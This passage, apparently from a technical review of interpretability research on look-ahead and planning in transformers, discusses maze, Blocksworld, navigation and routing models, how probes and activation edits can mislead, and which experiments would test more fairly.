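- Stan has learned positions, which means that it adds a separate trained vector for each place in the sequence. It solved 96.6% of the mazes.
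- Terry has rotary positions. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's place, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. It solved 94.3%.

Both models have six layers and about 19 million parameters.

In the prompt, each connection takes up four tokens: a cell, a connecting symbol, the other cell and a semicolon. The semicolon itself contains no information about the maze, but three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's attend from it to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two cells, and copy them to the semicolon's position. That position then holds the whole connection. The tree model joins its edges in a similar way, but at each edge's end node.

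If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads mostly copies cells of one colour and another mostly copies cells of the other. Neighbouring cells always have different colours, so together the two heads collect both ends of any connection. The third head splits its attention more often and sometimes does the job of one of the others. Terry's heads show no such clear pattern.

To find out how the models represent connections at these positions, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the first layer. It rewrites each vector of 512 numbers as 2,048 features, of which about 21 are active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions didn't affect the models' behaviour, though the error figures for Terry are weak evidence of this. Terry's average error was 8.18 with or without the replacement,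 and only 8.52 when the researchers set the vectors to zero.

It was harder to tell which features represent connections. Comparing mazes with and without a connection often gave too many candidates, because adding a connection can change the route and therefore the features related to the path. The researchers therefore trained decision trees, which are classifiers built from simple threshold tests, to predict from the features at a semicolon whether that semicolon belongs to a given connection. They used 10,000 examples per connection, half of them positive. The tests in a tree show which features carry the information. In Terry, one feature per connection was enough. In Stan, the trees needed both a feature specific to the connection and feature 1422, which all connections share. A second autoencoder trained on Stan gave the same result.

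The researchers also linked these features to the heads. They replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples without the connection, and measured how much the connection's feature changed. In Stan, the features that depended on each head followed the same chessboard pattern. This is causal evidence about how the model builds its map, but not about whether it uses the map to choose a route.

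### Adding and removing a passage

In Terry, feature 250 stands for the connection between cells (1,2) and (1,3). Spies and colleagues give an example in which they add this connection to a maze that doesn't have it:

1. They run the maze through the first layer, replace the resulting vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions, and confirm that the model still finds its original route.
2. At every semicolon, they set feature 250 to the highest value it reached in a small sample of mazes.
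3. They turn the edited features back into vectors and run the remaining five layers.
4. The model now writes a different route, as if the wall between (1,2) and (1,3) had gone. The prompt has not changed.

The researchers made edits of this kind on 200 examples for each connection. An edit counted as a success if the model acted as the changed maze required. They excluded mazes that the model had got wrong before the edit. Adding connections worked better than removing them.

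Spies and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on signs that a connection exists than on the absence of such signs. But the edits used to add and remove connections are also very unequal. A missing connection has no semicolon, so the researchers added it by switching its feature on at all of them, whereas in a real maze the feature would be active at only one. Removing a connection sets that one active feature to zero but leaves the two cells next to each other in the prompt, where later layers could still use them. So the difference in effect may come from the strength of the edits and not from how the models use their maps. Switching a feature on at a single semicolon would be a fairer comparison. The exact strength matters, because setting the added features to a fixed value of 10 mostly worked less well.

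In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, although the researchers switched on only the specific feature and not the shared one. Removing a connection never worked, but this has little to do with the map. Removing a connection from the only route through a maze would leave no solution, so the removal test uses mazes with an extra connection for the edit to delete. The extra connection makes the list of connections longer than any in Stan's training, and Stan fails on such lists even without an edit.

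Spies and colleagues attribute this to the learned positions, since only models with rotary positions could handle longer lists at all. Stan's attention heads may also help explain it. After position 100 in the prompt, they attend five and seven places back from the semicolon, to the previous connection. A complete 5 by 5 maze has 24 connections, or 96 tokens, so the change comes just after the list for such a maze would end.

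Still, Stan could sometimes use an extra connection added by an edit, even though it failed when the extra connection was in the prompt. It therefore seems to have trouble with processing a longer prompt rather than with finding a route on a map with one more connection.

### Why editing with a probe might fail

A linear probe gives one direction per connection. That should be enough to edit a connection in Terry, but in Stan the direction probably mixes the specific feature with the shared one. Pushing along it would then change both features, and later layers might no longer process the position as a normal semicolon.

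Spies and colleagues found that the specific feature minus 0.6 times the shared one best matched the output of Stan's heads. If the probe's direction is this same mixture, and both features are vectors of length one, strengthening the connection by 10 would lower the shared feature by 6, although its highest value in their examples is only about 1.5.

Spies and colleagues think that this explains the earlier failures, but they didn't test it by editing Stan and Terry along probe directions. A simpler explanation is that the earlier probes read the wrong token's vector. They used the token that opens the path, while the successful edits change the vectors at the semicolons. The opening token may hold a copy of the map that has little influence on the route, since every later position can still attend to the unedited semicolons. Probe edits at the semicolons of both models would help decide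 between these explanations. If the mixed code caused the failures, the edits should work in Terry and fail in Stan.

### Editing the map or the plan

The successful edits show that the choice of route depends on the map, but not that the model represents its future route. The edited features can't be part of a plan, because the prompt lists the connections before the origin and the target, so the vectors at the semicolons are the same wherever the route starts and ends.

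It is also unclear how the model finds a route on its map. It might trace the way back from the target, merge sets of reachable cells, or just estimate at each step which neighbouring cell is closer to the target. Any of these methods could produce a new route after the edit. As in the six-cell maze, an added passage is evidence of look-ahead only if it lies beyond the fork where the old and new routes separate. Spies and colleagues report success for each connection but do not break the results down by distance from that fork.

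In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) describe a model that has a map but apparently doesn't plan its route. They trained three-layer transformers on open 5-by-5 grids. The model receives a record of someone exploring the grid, with a new random vector for each cell, and has to output the best move from a given cell. The researchers could decode the cell's location and the goal's direction by the second layer. The model took a shorter path than the recorded one in over 60% of test runs, compared with 2% for a random policy. These paths often went through cells that weren't in the record.

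The model seems to work out the direction of the goal and move that way rather than plan a route. On an open grid, moving toward the goal is enough. The model's moves stayed correct when Fang and Rajan blocked attention from the current position to the records of cells along the route. In the second layer, only the records near the current cell and the goal mattered.

That rule would fail in a maze with walls, and Fang and Rajan found something different in branching mazes, where the model appears to trace connections back from the goal to the root and mark the records on that path. When it chooses a move, its last layer needs only the records that involve the current place. When they restricted that layer to records off the marked path, the model's output got worse. Fang and Rajan don't classify this as standard planning, because the model doesn't retrieve the intermediate steps when it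 makes its choice. But this is look-ahead, because the marks already contain information about those steps and the model computes the marks in the same forward pass. Blocking attention only from the final position can miss it, because the model computes the marks at other positions.

To test for a stored plan in a maze, researchers would have to change only the representation of a later cell on the route, leaving the map, origin and target alone. The natural place for this edit is the token that opens the path, because the model has received the target by then. Suppose the origin has three exits, the correct route goes up, and a cell X lies several steps along the exit to the right. The researchers would first need to find a direction in the activations that represents the route passing through X. They would take its value from another maze, where the route passes through X but starts by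 going down, and insert it into the model's activations for the first maze. As with the donor graph in the star-graph example, a move down would show only that the edit had carried over the other maze's first step, while a move right would be strong evidence of a plan.

Spies and colleagues didn't try an edit like this. It is harder than editing the map because the prompt lists every connection but not the later steps, so researchers don't know in advance whether the model stores those steps, or where.

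### The right answer through the wrong mechanism

Even the conclusion about the map rests on the assumption that the edits work through the network's normal computation. Switching on one feature at every semicolon creates a state that no input produces, and the network may then give the expected answer for an unrelated reason.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but setting it to 1 would switch the output to A's answer. If a researcher replaces B's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with A's, B's activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model gives A's answer. The effect comes entirely from the second number, which neither prompt normally activates,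 but the result can make it seem that the diagonal holds the fact that distinguishes the prompts.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, move activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is often harmless, because it may not affect later layers. But they also constructed a small network with two classes of input, where adding the average difference between the classes flips the answer. For one of the two inputs they edited, the flip comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs.

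In a real network, researchers usually don't know the true mechanism, so they can't check whether they would notice such a case. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

Here x is the input to one layer's feed-forward network, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on the test prompts. The unit is inactive on all of these prompts, so the model's answers to them stay the same. An edit that pushes x unusually far along u can activate the unit.

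The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen compared the model's answer after each edit with its answer when the planted pathways were off. If a successful edit stopped working with those pathways off, it had worked through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

They then tested whether researchers could identify these cases without knowing about the pathways. One method measures the edited activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbour. The other, a clamping test, limits later neurons to their ranges in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score ranges cover all models and both tasks.

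| Planted pathway | Distance from natural activations | Clamping test |
|---|---|---|
| New units that are normally silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Extra input to one existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Extra input to 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 |
| Extra input to 128 neurons, each kept within its normal range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 |

Distance is a poor and often misleading guide. Clamping works well except when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal. In those cases, first projecting the later activations onto patterns from similar natural runs helped. This method scored 0.73 to 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen2.5-7B on the verb task, but remained close to guessing on the pronoun task for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B.

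How researchers find an edit also matters. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces the desired answer. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways of the first three kinds were present during this training, 81–100% of the search's successes came mainly from them. Training that rewards only the right answer favors whatever produces it most easily. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that came mainly from planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

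Liu and Chen found much less cause for concern in unmodified models. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the most obvious directions, where about 30% of successes on the verb task relied heavily on such neurons. But this measure detected at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathway kept each neuron within its normal range, so the low percentages don't rule out abnormal combinations of individually normal values.

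None of these experiments involved mazes or switching autoencoder features, so their percentages don't carry over directly. We have good reasons to trust the maze edits more than the average successful intervention. The features are active in ordinary mazes at the semicolons of their connections, so they are not dormant. The researchers chose them because they predict connections, not because they change the route. The edits also act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely. Finally, the expected result is hard to produce by accident. In a task with only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer looks like a success, but most disturbances to a maze route would not produce a correct path through the new passage.

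Two further experiments could strengthen the case. In Terry, researchers could record the ranges of later neurons in mazes that have the extra connection, then keep the neurons within those ranges during the edited run. The second experiment, a gentler edit that doesn't lengthen the prompt, would work in both models. Researchers would choose a connection far from either route and replace the vector at its semicolon with one from a maze that lists the desired connection at the same place in the prompt. That position would then hold a natural activation, so if the model still used the new connection, an abnormal pathway would be a much less likely explanation.

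## Blocksworld planners tested by probing and blocking attention

Unlike the maze and path-finding models, which learned one kind of puzzle from scratch, the two models Men and colleagues adapted to Blocksworld, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, were pretrained language models. The researchers looked for later steps of the plan in the activations, then blocked attention to earlier steps to see how much the models depended on them.

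### Two adapted language models

The models needed few examples because they were already pretrained. Men and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on 567 optimal plans for three epochs. The puzzles have four to six blocks in at most four piles, and the longest plans have six steps. Picking up a block and putting it down count as separate steps, so a six-step plan moves only three blocks. Plan length is only an upper bound on the look-ahead depth d.

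Every second blank is easier to fill in because the prompt already names the block, as in "stack white on-top-of", and the model only has to say where it goes. If the block is going to its final position, the goal contains the answer.

On the hardest puzzles, with six blocks and six steps, Llama-2 completed 61% of the plans and Vicuna 63%. The activation analysis uses 400 correctly solved puzzles of this kind.

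### Where the answer comes from

Men and colleagues first looked for the components that produce the answer. They took the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward network in each layer at the last token, converted them directly into logits, and checked whether the top word matched the model's final answer. The attention outputs matched more often than the feed-forward outputs. The answer stabilized in the residual stream between layers 15 and 20 of 32.

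They then estimated which parts of the prompt feed this attention. For two tokens in a given layer, the score is

I = |Σₕ Aₕ · ∂loss/∂Aₕ|

Here Aₕ is the attention weight between the tokens in head h, and the derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The goal scored high at all six steps. Recent steps scored higher than older ones. At step five, for example, steps three and four scored higher than steps one and two. The formula estimates how a small change in attention would affect the loss without making the change, so this evidence isn't from an intervention.

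Neither result provides much evidence about look-ahead. The colour the model has to name is already in the prompt, and attention heads routinely copy from the prompt. Even a planner that considers only the next action has to read the goal.

### Reading later steps in advance

Men and colleagues trained probes on each layer and each part of the prompt to predict the answers at all six steps. In Llama-2, a probe at step one predicted the answer at step six with an accuracy of 0.51. Probes were more accurate the closer they were to the step they predicted.

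Picking at random from six colours and the table would give an accuracy of about 0.14, which is too low a baseline. In the full version of the earlier example, white sits on gray, gray on red, and red on blue, with black and green standing separately. The goal has gray on black and red on blue. Only gray on black is new, so the plan ends with that move. Comparing the two arrangements once is enough to find this last move, without working out the moves in between. Even a guess has a good chance, since only black and blue have another block on top of them in the goal.

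Men and colleagues report no chance level or control for these probes. They could have trained the same probes on the models before fine-tuning, or measured the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

The sample is also small, with 320 cases for training and 80 for testing, so an accuracy of 0.51 has a margin of error of about ±0.11. That figure is also the highest among the probes, which biases it upward. If there were 32 probes, one per layer, each with a true accuracy of 0.40 and independent errors, the best one would score about 0.51 on average. Probes in neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors, so the real inflation is probably smaller. The small training set biases accuracy downward, because a probe with thousands of inputs and only 320 training examples will miss some of the information in those inputs.

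When only successful plans are used, a probe also can't distinguish the model's plan from facts about the puzzle, because the steps the model is going to take are the same as the correct steps. Failed plans would be more informative. If a probe at step one could predict the wrong colour that the model names at step five, that would be good evidence that the model had a plan.

### Hiding the earlier steps

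In their causal test, Men and colleagues hid the colour words in all the earlier steps by zeroing their attention keys, then made one step visible again. At step six, restoring step two raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.24. At step five, restoring step three gave the largest rise, 0.46. They argue that a greedy planner would gain nothing from earlier steps, and they take the rise as causal proof of look-ahead.

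This argument fails because a greedy planner also needs the blocks' current positions, and the prompt gives only their starting positions. In the four-step puzzle with the white, gray and black blocks, the first two steps move white off gray and onto the table, and the third should pick up gray. If the first two steps are hidden, a greedy planner picks up white again, because white starts on top of gray. If they are visible, it picks up gray. The probability of the correct answer therefore rises sharply, even though the planner never plans beyond the next action.

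The result for step five has a similar explanation. The model picks up a block at both steps three and five. If it has learned not to move the same block twice, its choice at step five depends on which block it picked up at step three.

The test also measures how earlier steps affect a later choice, which is the wrong direction for detecting look-ahead. It would still be relevant if the model worked out step six early, stored it at step two and read it back when needed. But hiding step two removes the block's name as well as anything else stored there, so the test can't separate the effect of losing a stored plan from the effect of losing the name.

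Zeroing a word's key can even increase the attention it receives, because matching scores can be negative. A score of −3 gives a word about a twentieth of the weight that a score of zero would (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so zeroing that word's key increases its weight about twentyfold relative to the other words.

Researchers could separate look-ahead from keeping track of the blocks by fine-tuning the models on prompts that also state the current arrangement at every step. A greedy planner would then not need the earlier steps, so hiding them should make no difference. If restoring step two still raised the probability of the right answer at step six, the model would have to be getting something other than the current arrangement from step two, possibly a stored plan.

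Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, already generate plans with a procedure like this, dropping the history after each action and restarting the model from the new state. Their results give a reason not to judge the experiment by whole plans. On Blocksworld problems with eight blocks, one more than the largest in training, their plan-writing model solved every problem when it could read its earlier actions and none when it restarted after each one, possibly because a model with no record of its moves can undo the last one and keep returning to the same states. Comparing the probability of a single next step would avoid this problem.

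### Valid actions and block positions

Men and colleagues trained probes to detect in fine-tuned planners how the blocks were currently arranged, and the probes became less accurate as the plan went on.

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) studied a harder version of the task, in which the model writes the whole plan itself. They fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on puzzles with three to five blocks and on a package-delivery task. At a random point in each plan, they tried every possible next action, valid or not, and trained linear probes on the resulting activations.

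The probes for whether an action was valid reached an F1 score of about 1 by the middle layers. This is a strong result, because often more than 90% of the actions were invalid, and a probe that always predicted "invalid" would score zero. The probes for individual facts about the state did less well. In models trained on random moves, a probe could detect perfectly whether the robot arm was empty, but not which block was on which. These models still wrote valid plans 97% of the time, so they must get the blocks' positions in some other way, perhaps from a representation that a linear probe can't read.

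Emami and colleagues also compared three kinds of training plans. One kind came from random walks, in which every action is valid but has no purpose. Another came from random walks that never return to an earlier state, and the third was optimal plans. They used the same number of plans of each kind and repeated every training run with three random seeds. The Blocksworld results, in percent, were:

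| Training plans | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | All valid actions ranked above invalid ones | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 7 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks without repeated states | 99 | 36 | 53 | 28 |
| Optimal plans | 100 | 9 | 59 | 31 |

The ranking uses the probabilities the model gives to the actions. A model trained on optimal plans should give a valid but pointless action a low probability, so a low ranking score doesn't mean it plans badly. The validity probes still worked well on the activations of the model with the best ranking score, but that model reached none of the goals with six blocks, so encoding which actions are valid is not enough to reach a goal.

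The comparison between training sets is causal evidence about the effects of training data. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that the probes don't show a causal link between the representations and the model's predictions. An obvious next test of the model's knowledge of the rules would be to edit the direction for validity, much as Spies and colleagues edited connections in mazes, and check whether the model starts to write invalid actions. Neither kind of probe tests for later steps, so this study provides no evidence of a plan.

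### Interventions on the meaning of actions and on a goal vector

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) did intervene on a much larger model, QwQ-32B, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It solved 96% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles but only 35% when unrelated words replaced the names of the actions and relations (for example, "attack" for "pick up"). As the model reasoned, its activations for the same action under different names grew more alike, up to about 7,000 tokens into the text.

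To test whether this helps, the researchers collected these vectors from late in successful attempts and added them early in new ones. At each mention of an action or relation, they changed the activation h to

h′ = (2/3)h + (1/3)v

and rescaled it to its original length. Here v is the late vector for the same action or relation. From layer 20 onward, vectors averaged over many sets of names improved accuracy the most, vectors from the same set of names less, and random vectors the least. In early layers, even random vectors helped, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meanings. Subtracting the late vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones.

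The random and shuffled controls make this a better causal test than hiding the history, although the effects are modest. It shows that the model's understanding of the action words affects its success, but the vectors don't represent which actions come later. The model also plans over thousands of written tokens, so it has much less need to look ahead within one forward pass.

Gupta and Pignatelli (2026), in *LS-AR*, tested something closer to a plan, but they had built it into the model. Their 32-million-parameter Blocksworld model has an extra channel carrying a vector trained to predict the average representation of the correct plan. Replacing this vector with noise cut success from at least 95% to zero. An ordinary model of the same size without the channel solved 96% of the puzzles, so the task doesn't require such a vector. The noise result shows that a network trained with the channel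 comes to depend on it, but not whether the network uses the information about later steps, because noise also removes everything else in the vector.

### Puzzles that require look-ahead

A deeper problem for all these studies is that Blocksworld is easy to solve without look-ahead. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) describes a simple strategy of putting every block on the table, then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block. If blocks already in their final position stay there, the plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one, since every other block has to move at least once. *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* (Slaney and Thiebaux) found that simple methods do much better than this worst case on average.

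Reaching the goal is therefore not evidence of look-ahead. Requiring the shortest plan, as Men and colleagues do, is a stricter test, but it often doesn't show look-ahead either. Gupta and Nau give another rule, which moves a block straight to its final position if any block can go there, and otherwise puts one of the free blocks on the table. This rule always finds a shortest plan unless some blocks are deadlocked, meaning they are in each other's way or a block is in its own way. Finding the shortest plan is hard only because a puzzle can contain several deadlocks, and moving one block may resolve more of them than moving another.

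A good test case therefore needs overlapping deadlocks. Here is one with six blocks:

- Start: A on B, C on D, E on F
- Goal: E on C on B, and A on D on F

No block can go to its final position yet, so one has to go to the table first. The best choice is A. C can then go onto B, E onto C, D onto F and A onto D, for a total of five moves. If C or E goes to the table first, still no block can go to its final position, and the plan takes at least six moves.

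A and E each sit on a block that is already in place, and each ends up on top of a tower of three. Moving A, unlike moving E, lets C go onto B next. Choosing the first move requires looking ahead to that second one, so d is 2, counted in moves.

The plans of Men and colleagues are too short for this kind of puzzle. Two deadlocks that share a block involve three blocks. All three have to move, at least one of them twice, so the solution takes at least four moves, and their longest plans have three. Some of their puzzles may still require look-ahead because the limit of four piles rules out putting all six blocks on the table at once. A block may then have to go on top of another pile, where it could get in the way later. But they don't analyse such cases separately or report how many of their puzzles a greedy rule would solve.

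The example also suggests a causal test. If the start stays the same but the goal becomes A on C on F and E on D on B, the best first move is to put E on the table, because C now has to go onto F, which is under E. Researchers could run the model on the original goal and replace its representation of C's destination, B, with a representation of F taken from a different puzzle, where F is free and C can go onto it immediately. If the model then picked up C, the patch would have carried over the other puzzle's finished answer. If it still picked up A, it wasn't using that representation. If it picked up E, it must have combined C's new destination with the fact that E is on top of F, which would be strong evidence of look-ahead.

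## Subgoals and future choices in navigation and routing models

If you see someone set out for the post office and then the baker, you may be able to guess that they're going to the post office, but you have no way of knowing about the baker. A network that predicts behaviour can be in the same position. It may represent the current subgoal, the stage of the task under way now, and nothing about the stage after it. Of the two studies discussed here, one found a current subgoal inside navigation models, and the other found later choices in a routing model that affect the present one. (The "subgoals" of the tree model were something else, the nodes from which register tokens start extra climbs.)

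### Predicting agents with hidden goals

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the moves of agents that visit coloured cells in a set order. An agent fails if it steps on a wrong colour. There were two environments:

- The grid world has 7 by 7 cells, of which eight are coloured and four are walls. The agent moves one cell at a time. A subgoal is a pair of colours that always come in the same order, so there are four subgoals.
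- In the "ant" environment, a simulated four-legged robot walks over a 4 by 4 grid with four coloured cells and one wall. Each action sets the torque at eight joints. A subgoal is a single colour, so there are again four.

The grid model was a six-layer transformer with vectors of 256 numbers and about 3 million parameters. The ant model was an eight-layer state-space model, which carries a running summary forward instead of attending to earlier positions, so the ant results are not evidence about transformers.

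The training data contained what the agents saw and did, but no rewards or subgoal labels, so only the agents' behaviour reflected the four subgoals, A, B, C and D. Every training task has three subgoals in a row, where A is followed by C or D, B by A or D, C by A or B, and D by B or C. The data covers all 16 sequences that these rules allow. The grid test is A, B, C, D, A, B, which is twice as long as any training task and contains only transitions that the network has never seen. The ant test is A, B, C, D.

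The networks learned to predict the next action and the next observation, with the weight on the observation target depending on the environment. When that weight was very small, some grid models never formed usable subgoal representations. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect this is a quirk of their environment.

### Reading the current subgoal

In the grid transformer, linear probes identified the current subgoal correctly about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onward, compared with 25% for guessing among four subgoals. The probes assigned the correct subgoal more probability as the agent moved and its destination became clearer.

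An observer who remembered only the colours visited could exceed 50% accuracy. Once the agent reaches the first colour of a pair, the subgoal is certain, because only one pair starts with that colour. On the way to the first colour, knowing the previous subgoal leaves two options, or four at the very start. If all tasks are equally common and all stretches equally long, the observer would be right about 71% of the time.

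The probes therefore miss much of the information in the move history. The model may still have access to it, because a transformer can attend to earlier moves and doesn't have to store a summary of them at the current position.

### Making a model pursue a chosen subgoal

To find out whether they could control the subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network and inserted a learned matrix U at one layer. There was a separate matrix, or controller, for each subgoal. It changes the activation e at every time step to

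e′ = e + Ue

They trained each controller on labelled examples until the network's predictions matched the moves of agents pursuing that controller's subgoal. Because U multiplies the current activation, the change can depend on where the agent is. In the test, they switched on the controllers in the right order, moving to the next whenever the agent completed a subgoal.

Kobayashi and colleagues describe the controlled networks' success rate on the longer, recombined tasks as high. A pretrained network that sampled its own actions had about a one-in-a-million chance of solving them. Each controller is a single matrix, so it has to rely on the remaining layers to turn "go to blue" into a series of moves around obstacles. Controllers also worked better in networks that had trained for longer, which suggests that they use something the network learned.

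This doesn't prove that the network normally uses the representation that the probes decode. A controller may act along different directions from a probe, and a trained edit may work through an abnormal pathway, as in Liu and Chen's experiments. Running the probes on a controlled network would help test this. If the controller for B works through the network's own subgoal representation, the probes in later layers should start to decode B.

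Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the labels. They added a second network, the metacontroller, which reads the activations and generates controllers from a short code z. At each time step t, a gate β between 0 and 1 decides how far to replace the old code with a new proposal z̃:

z(t) = β z̃(t) + (1 − β) z(t−1)

After training, the gate stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to near 1 when the agent changed subgoals, although it was given no information about where the changes were. When the underlying network and the metacontroller were trained together, the gate usually switched once at the beginning and never again. The subgoals therefore seem to be natural units in the activations of a network that has already learned to predict behaviour.

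The discovered codes had weaker effects than the labelled controllers. In the ant environment, switching on a code for a chosen colour partway through a run raised the share of runs that reached that colour from 23% to 36%. For the unseen transition from A to B, the share rose from 10% to 24%. The researchers had collected these codes from random runs in other layouts, so some were probably poor examples.

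### Why the middle layers are best for control

Probes could read the subgoal from the middle of the network up to the last layers, but controllers worked best near the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this is because a subgoal covers many time steps, and the network needs several layers to turn it into the next move. A controller inserted near the output leaves too few layers.

Probes don't have this problem, because they can still read what a middle layer added to the residual stream long after it has stopped affecting the output. Near the output, the residual stream also contains the chosen move, which can help a probe identify the subgoal. But in networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, probe accuracy fell again close to the output, perhaps because the last layers keep mainly what the next move requires.

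The explanation doesn't cover the early layers, where many layers still follow the controller. Those later layers may still infer a subgoal from the agent's past moves and override the one the controller has set. Or the early activations may not yet contain enough information about the agent's surroundings for a single matrix to use.

### The current subgoal and the next one

These results don't show that the network represents the subgoal after the current one. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't probe for later subgoals, and in the successful runs the order always came from outside the network. In the labelled test, the researchers supplied it. In a later experiment, a separate policy learned the order through reinforcement learning, by choosing codes and receiving a reward only when the whole sequence was right. Using the network's subgoal representations, this policy reached a high success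 rate, while ordinary reinforcement learning didn't start learning within a million episodes.

During training, the metacontroller receives a summary of the entire trajectory, including future steps, because an agent's first steps are often ambiguous. An agent heading for red may start out exactly like one heading for green. The underlying network doesn't receive this summary, and Kobayashi and colleagues write that the network can at best infer the subgoal from what it has observed so far.

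Looking further ahead would also have done little to improve the network's predictions on the training data. If all tasks are equally common, the agents go on from A to C and D equally often, so the network can't predict which comes next. That information wouldn't help anyway, because the shortest route to a given cell is the same whatever the agent does afterwards. A network can therefore predict these agents perfectly while ignoring every subgoal but the current one.

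The current subgoal lies beyond the next move, and using it may involve some look-ahead on the way to that subgoal. Wrong colours act as obstacles and sometimes block the direct path. But a network can often just step towards the target, as Fang and Rajan's models seemed to do on open grids. The controller experiments don't show whether the network works out a route.

A task rewards planning across subgoals only if the best first choice depends on the second subgoal. Suppose the agent must reach a red cell and then a blue one, and the grid has two red cells, either of which counts. One is nearer to the agent, but the other is on the way to blue. If the network heads for the farther red cell, researchers could replace its representation of blue's location with that of a location close to the nearer red cell. If the network then changed direction, that would mean the later subgoal had influenced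 its first move.

### Networks that build a tour

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest closed tour through a set of points. The first choice depends on later ones, because going to the nearest point now can force a long detour later. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) studies three transformers that build a tour one point at a time.

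The main model studied is LEHD, from *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder* (2023). It has a one-layer encoder, which turns each point into a vector, and a six-layer decoder, which chooses the next point. At every step, the decoder receives the starting point, the current point and all unvisited points. LEHD learned by imitating good solutions, while the other two models, AM and POMO, learned through reinforcement learning. AM and POMO do most of their computation in the encoder, before choosing any points, and use a single decoder layer to choose each one.

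All three models were trained on problems with 100 random points. On such problems, LEHD's tours are 0.6% longer than the shortest possible, POMO's 0.9% and AM's 4.4%. With 500 points, LEHD's are 1.6% longer, POMO's 34% and AM's 21%. AM and POMO mostly follow a fixed pattern, sweeping around the start in one direction while moving back and forth between the edge and the interior.

LEHD makes each choice in a new forward pass and carries no intermediate results over from the previous one. It must therefore compute any plan within a single pass, so evidence of a plan bears directly on look-ahead. However, the look-ahead depth d of these problems is unknown. The best next point can in principle depend on all the remaining points, but the nearest point is often the right choice.

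### What probes can read from the routing models

According to Askari and colleagues, an earlier study of the same three models, *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (2025), found that linear probes could recover the distances between points and distinguish the edge in the best tour from the edge to the nearest point. The study did not alter these representations, so the models might not use them. The best next edge is also a fact about the next step, and a model could identify it by planning or by using a good rule of thumb.

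Askari and colleagues trained their probes on later steps. For every unvisited point, a probe gives a score based on that point's vector in the decoder, and the highest score is its guess for the point that LEHD will visit a certain number of steps later. The right answer is LEHD's own later choice, even where the best tour goes elsewhere. These are the accuracies for the fifth decoder layer, in percent, counting the next point as one step ahead:

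| Steps ahead | 100 points, all states | 100 points, LEHD skips the nearest point | 500 points, all states | 500 points, LEHD skips the nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 | 78.2 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 58.1 | 39.4 | 43.6 | 30.3 |
| 4 | 32.9 | 30.1 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 17.4 |

For AM and POMO, accuracy dropped sharply after the first step. This comparison is useful but imperfect, because the probes had to read different quantities in these models.

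The columns for skipped points are meant to show that the probes don't just predict the nearest point, but they rule this out only for the next step. If LEHD skips the nearest point, it may well go there immediately afterwards, in which case a probe that always predicted the nearest point would be right two steps ahead. Askari and colleagues don't report how accurate such a probe would be. The best check would be to train the same probes on only the distances between the points and see how much the decoder's vectors improve accuracy.

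### Moving the end of the tour

The researchers used activation patching on the tour's starting point, where the tour also has to end. Before the decoder ran, they replaced the starting point's vector with that of a point LEHD had already visited. They then compared the rest of the tour with the original by finding the largest set of points that came in the same order in both and dividing its size by the number of remaining points. They also made this comparison with the original tour reversed.

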